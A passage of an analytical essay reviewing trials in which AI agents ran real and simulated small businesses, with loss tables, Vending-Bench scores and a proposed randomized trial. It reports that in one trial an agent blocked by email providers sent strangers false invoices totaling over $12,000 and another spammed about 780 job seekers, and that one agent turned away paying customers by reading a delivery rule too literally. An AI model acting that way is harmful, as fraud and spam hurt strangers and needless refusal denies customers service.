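The more recent is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours.

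| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away some paying customers because it took the delivery rule very literally. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

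Doing nothing may even be the right policy over 77 hours, because an experiment pays for itself through later sales and these businesses had almost no time for them. An owner who expects to trade for years should accept a loss in the first three days to find out what sells. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether an agent explored badly or correctly saw no point in exploring.

Claude Fable 5.2 did try to sell. It spent about $1,711 and made eleven sales worth $698, so the average sale brought in $63 and cost about $156. It also had little chance to learn from its results, because it got so few clicks. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 1.7%, eleven sales imply about 650 clicks across all five businesses. By the formula in the previous section, an agent needs about 840 clicks per page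 to tell a page that converts 1.7% of visitors from one that converts 4%.

The other trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), was less restrained. It gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They made no revenue. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

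Some of the other agents tried things that no responsible owner would. When email providers blocked one agent's messages, it began sending strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, but a shop that behaved this way could permanently lose its reputation. In the first section's terms, the agents were exploring irreversible actions.

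These trials suggest that current models tend to explore too little or in the wrong places when nobody organises the search for them. They are weak evidence about what the models could do with more time and a sensible set of options. A small firm could also have the model propose displays, products or prices, and let the owner or an ordinary bandit algorithm decide how often to try each one. Huang and colleagues' stock-ordering system already works roughly like this.

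### An office shop in two phases

*Project Vend* describes the longest-running real trial, which began in early 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock by email and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and played the part of the wholesaler.

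The shop lost money, but seldom because the agent lacked general knowledge. The agent quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk when asked. But it raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for cola even after a customer pointed out that the fridge next to it had the same cola for free. Another offer, of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, gave the agent the result of a price experiment without having to run one. The agent didn't use it, and replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

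The agent didn't retain what it did learn. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and compare suppliers' prices in a web browser. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

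A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of this agent. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Similarly, twenty shops that all take advice from one model could tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

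### A café and a shop open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. This gave its agents a harder job than selling in an office, where the customers are already in the building.

An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, manages the café and sends instructions to human baristas. It started with $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by May 12 the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. The agent had arranged electricity, outdoor seating permits and wholesaler accounts. It had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches.

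Six months later, the café still wasn't making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the language model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

At that volume, the agent can hardly learn from its own results. If customers decide independently, testing whether a new menu raises sales from ten a day to eleven would take 160 days with each menu by the standard formula, or 320 in all. The café therefore depends almost entirely on knowledge from elsewhere, which so far has not been enough to bring in customers.

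Luna, an agent based on Claude, hired staff and negotiated with suppliers for Andon Market, the San Francisco shop. The shop began with $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*. If it lost $8,000 a month, for example, that money would last just over a year.

*On Running a Real Business*, which the agent posted 13 days after the shop opened, mentions that the lease runs for three years. The post reports growing revenue but concedes that "the novelty brings people in once." This is a form of drift, because sales to curious visitors in April are a poor guide to demand in November. An agent that based its orders on the April sales would buy too much.

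Both agents also lose information. An Andon Labs staff member told reporters that Mona forgets earlier orders once they drop out of its context window. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. If an agent loses the result of a test that cost $1,125, a small shop has to pay for the test again or do without the answer.

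### Why simulated profits are so much higher

The same kinds of model do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and pay $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

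On September 23, 2026, the three highest scores were:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |

GPT-6 Astra made about $41 a day, twice the profit of the example shop. Ten weeks later, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in MMM-Bench. The results can't be compared directly, because GPT-6 Astra had a year and a working machine, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 77 hours and no business. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. In the simulator, the designers supply the customers, and the agent mainly has to buy well and keep the machine full. The café and the San Francisco shop first have to give people a reason to come in.

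The office shop is closer to the simulated machine, since its customers work a few steps away. Its real results have also improved the most. This fits the pattern from the section on simulators, where methods for ordering stock transferred better than methods that have to predict customers' reactions.

### How much the trials can show

Developers have a reasonable case that the problems are temporary. Anthropic argued after the first phase that most of the failures had clear remedies, and the second phase largely confirmed this. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it became a bit boring. A year on, he doubted that humans could do much better. Anthropic also points out that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive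 with a person at a lower cost.

Critics doubt that these are serious businesses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. News coverage brings in customers an ordinary shop wouldn't get, so the sales figures may overstate how well the agent runs the shop. If the publicity is worth more to Andon Labs than the shop loses, the company has good reason to keep it open even if it is failing.

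The agents have had more help than some accounts imply. Fortune describes the office machine as a business that an agent runs "with no human input", but Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention by its staff. In December 2025, Anthropic said that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, and a person had to approve every purchase. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal at Andon Market. That sensibly protects the employee, but it means the trial doesn't show what the agent would do alone.

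The improvement in the office shop looks real, though its cause is unclear. The model, the tools and the procedures all changed during the trial, and Anthropic says the customers, who were its own employees, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts. A shop with the old model and the new tools might have done almost as well.

None of these shops was compared with a similar one run by people, either. Many new cafés lose money in their first months under human managers, and a person might also have failed to fill the one in Stockholm. Andon Labs also absorbs any losses, such as when an agent orders too many gloves, so the trials leave out the danger that matters most to a small-business owner, which is losing their savings.

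### A trial that would settle it

A fair test would randomly assign a large number of similar small shops to three groups. In the first, a hired manager would run each shop. In the second, an agent would run each shop and could experiment freely. In the third, the same agent would have to choose products and prices at the start, using general knowledge and the records of other shops. After that, it could reorder stock and pass on changes in suppliers' costs, but not try anything new.

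Comparing the first two groups would show whether the agent manages as well as a person, and comparing the second and third would show whether knowledge from elsewhere can replace experiments. If the agents that couldn't experiment earned as much as those that could, a small firm would have little reason to pay for its own experiments.

Every shop would start with the same cash and close if the money ran out. The researchers would keep the same version of the model for the whole year, avoid publicity, and charge each shop for its computing and every hour of human help. A year would include each season once and give some local conditions time to change.

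The number of shops needed depends on how much profits vary. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in annual profit, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, each of the three groups needs about 64 shops, or 192 in all. Comparing closure rates takes more shops, about 204 per group to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 20%. Andon Labs has two shops open to the public, but a franchise or a vending company with a few hundred sites could run the profit comparison without opening any more.
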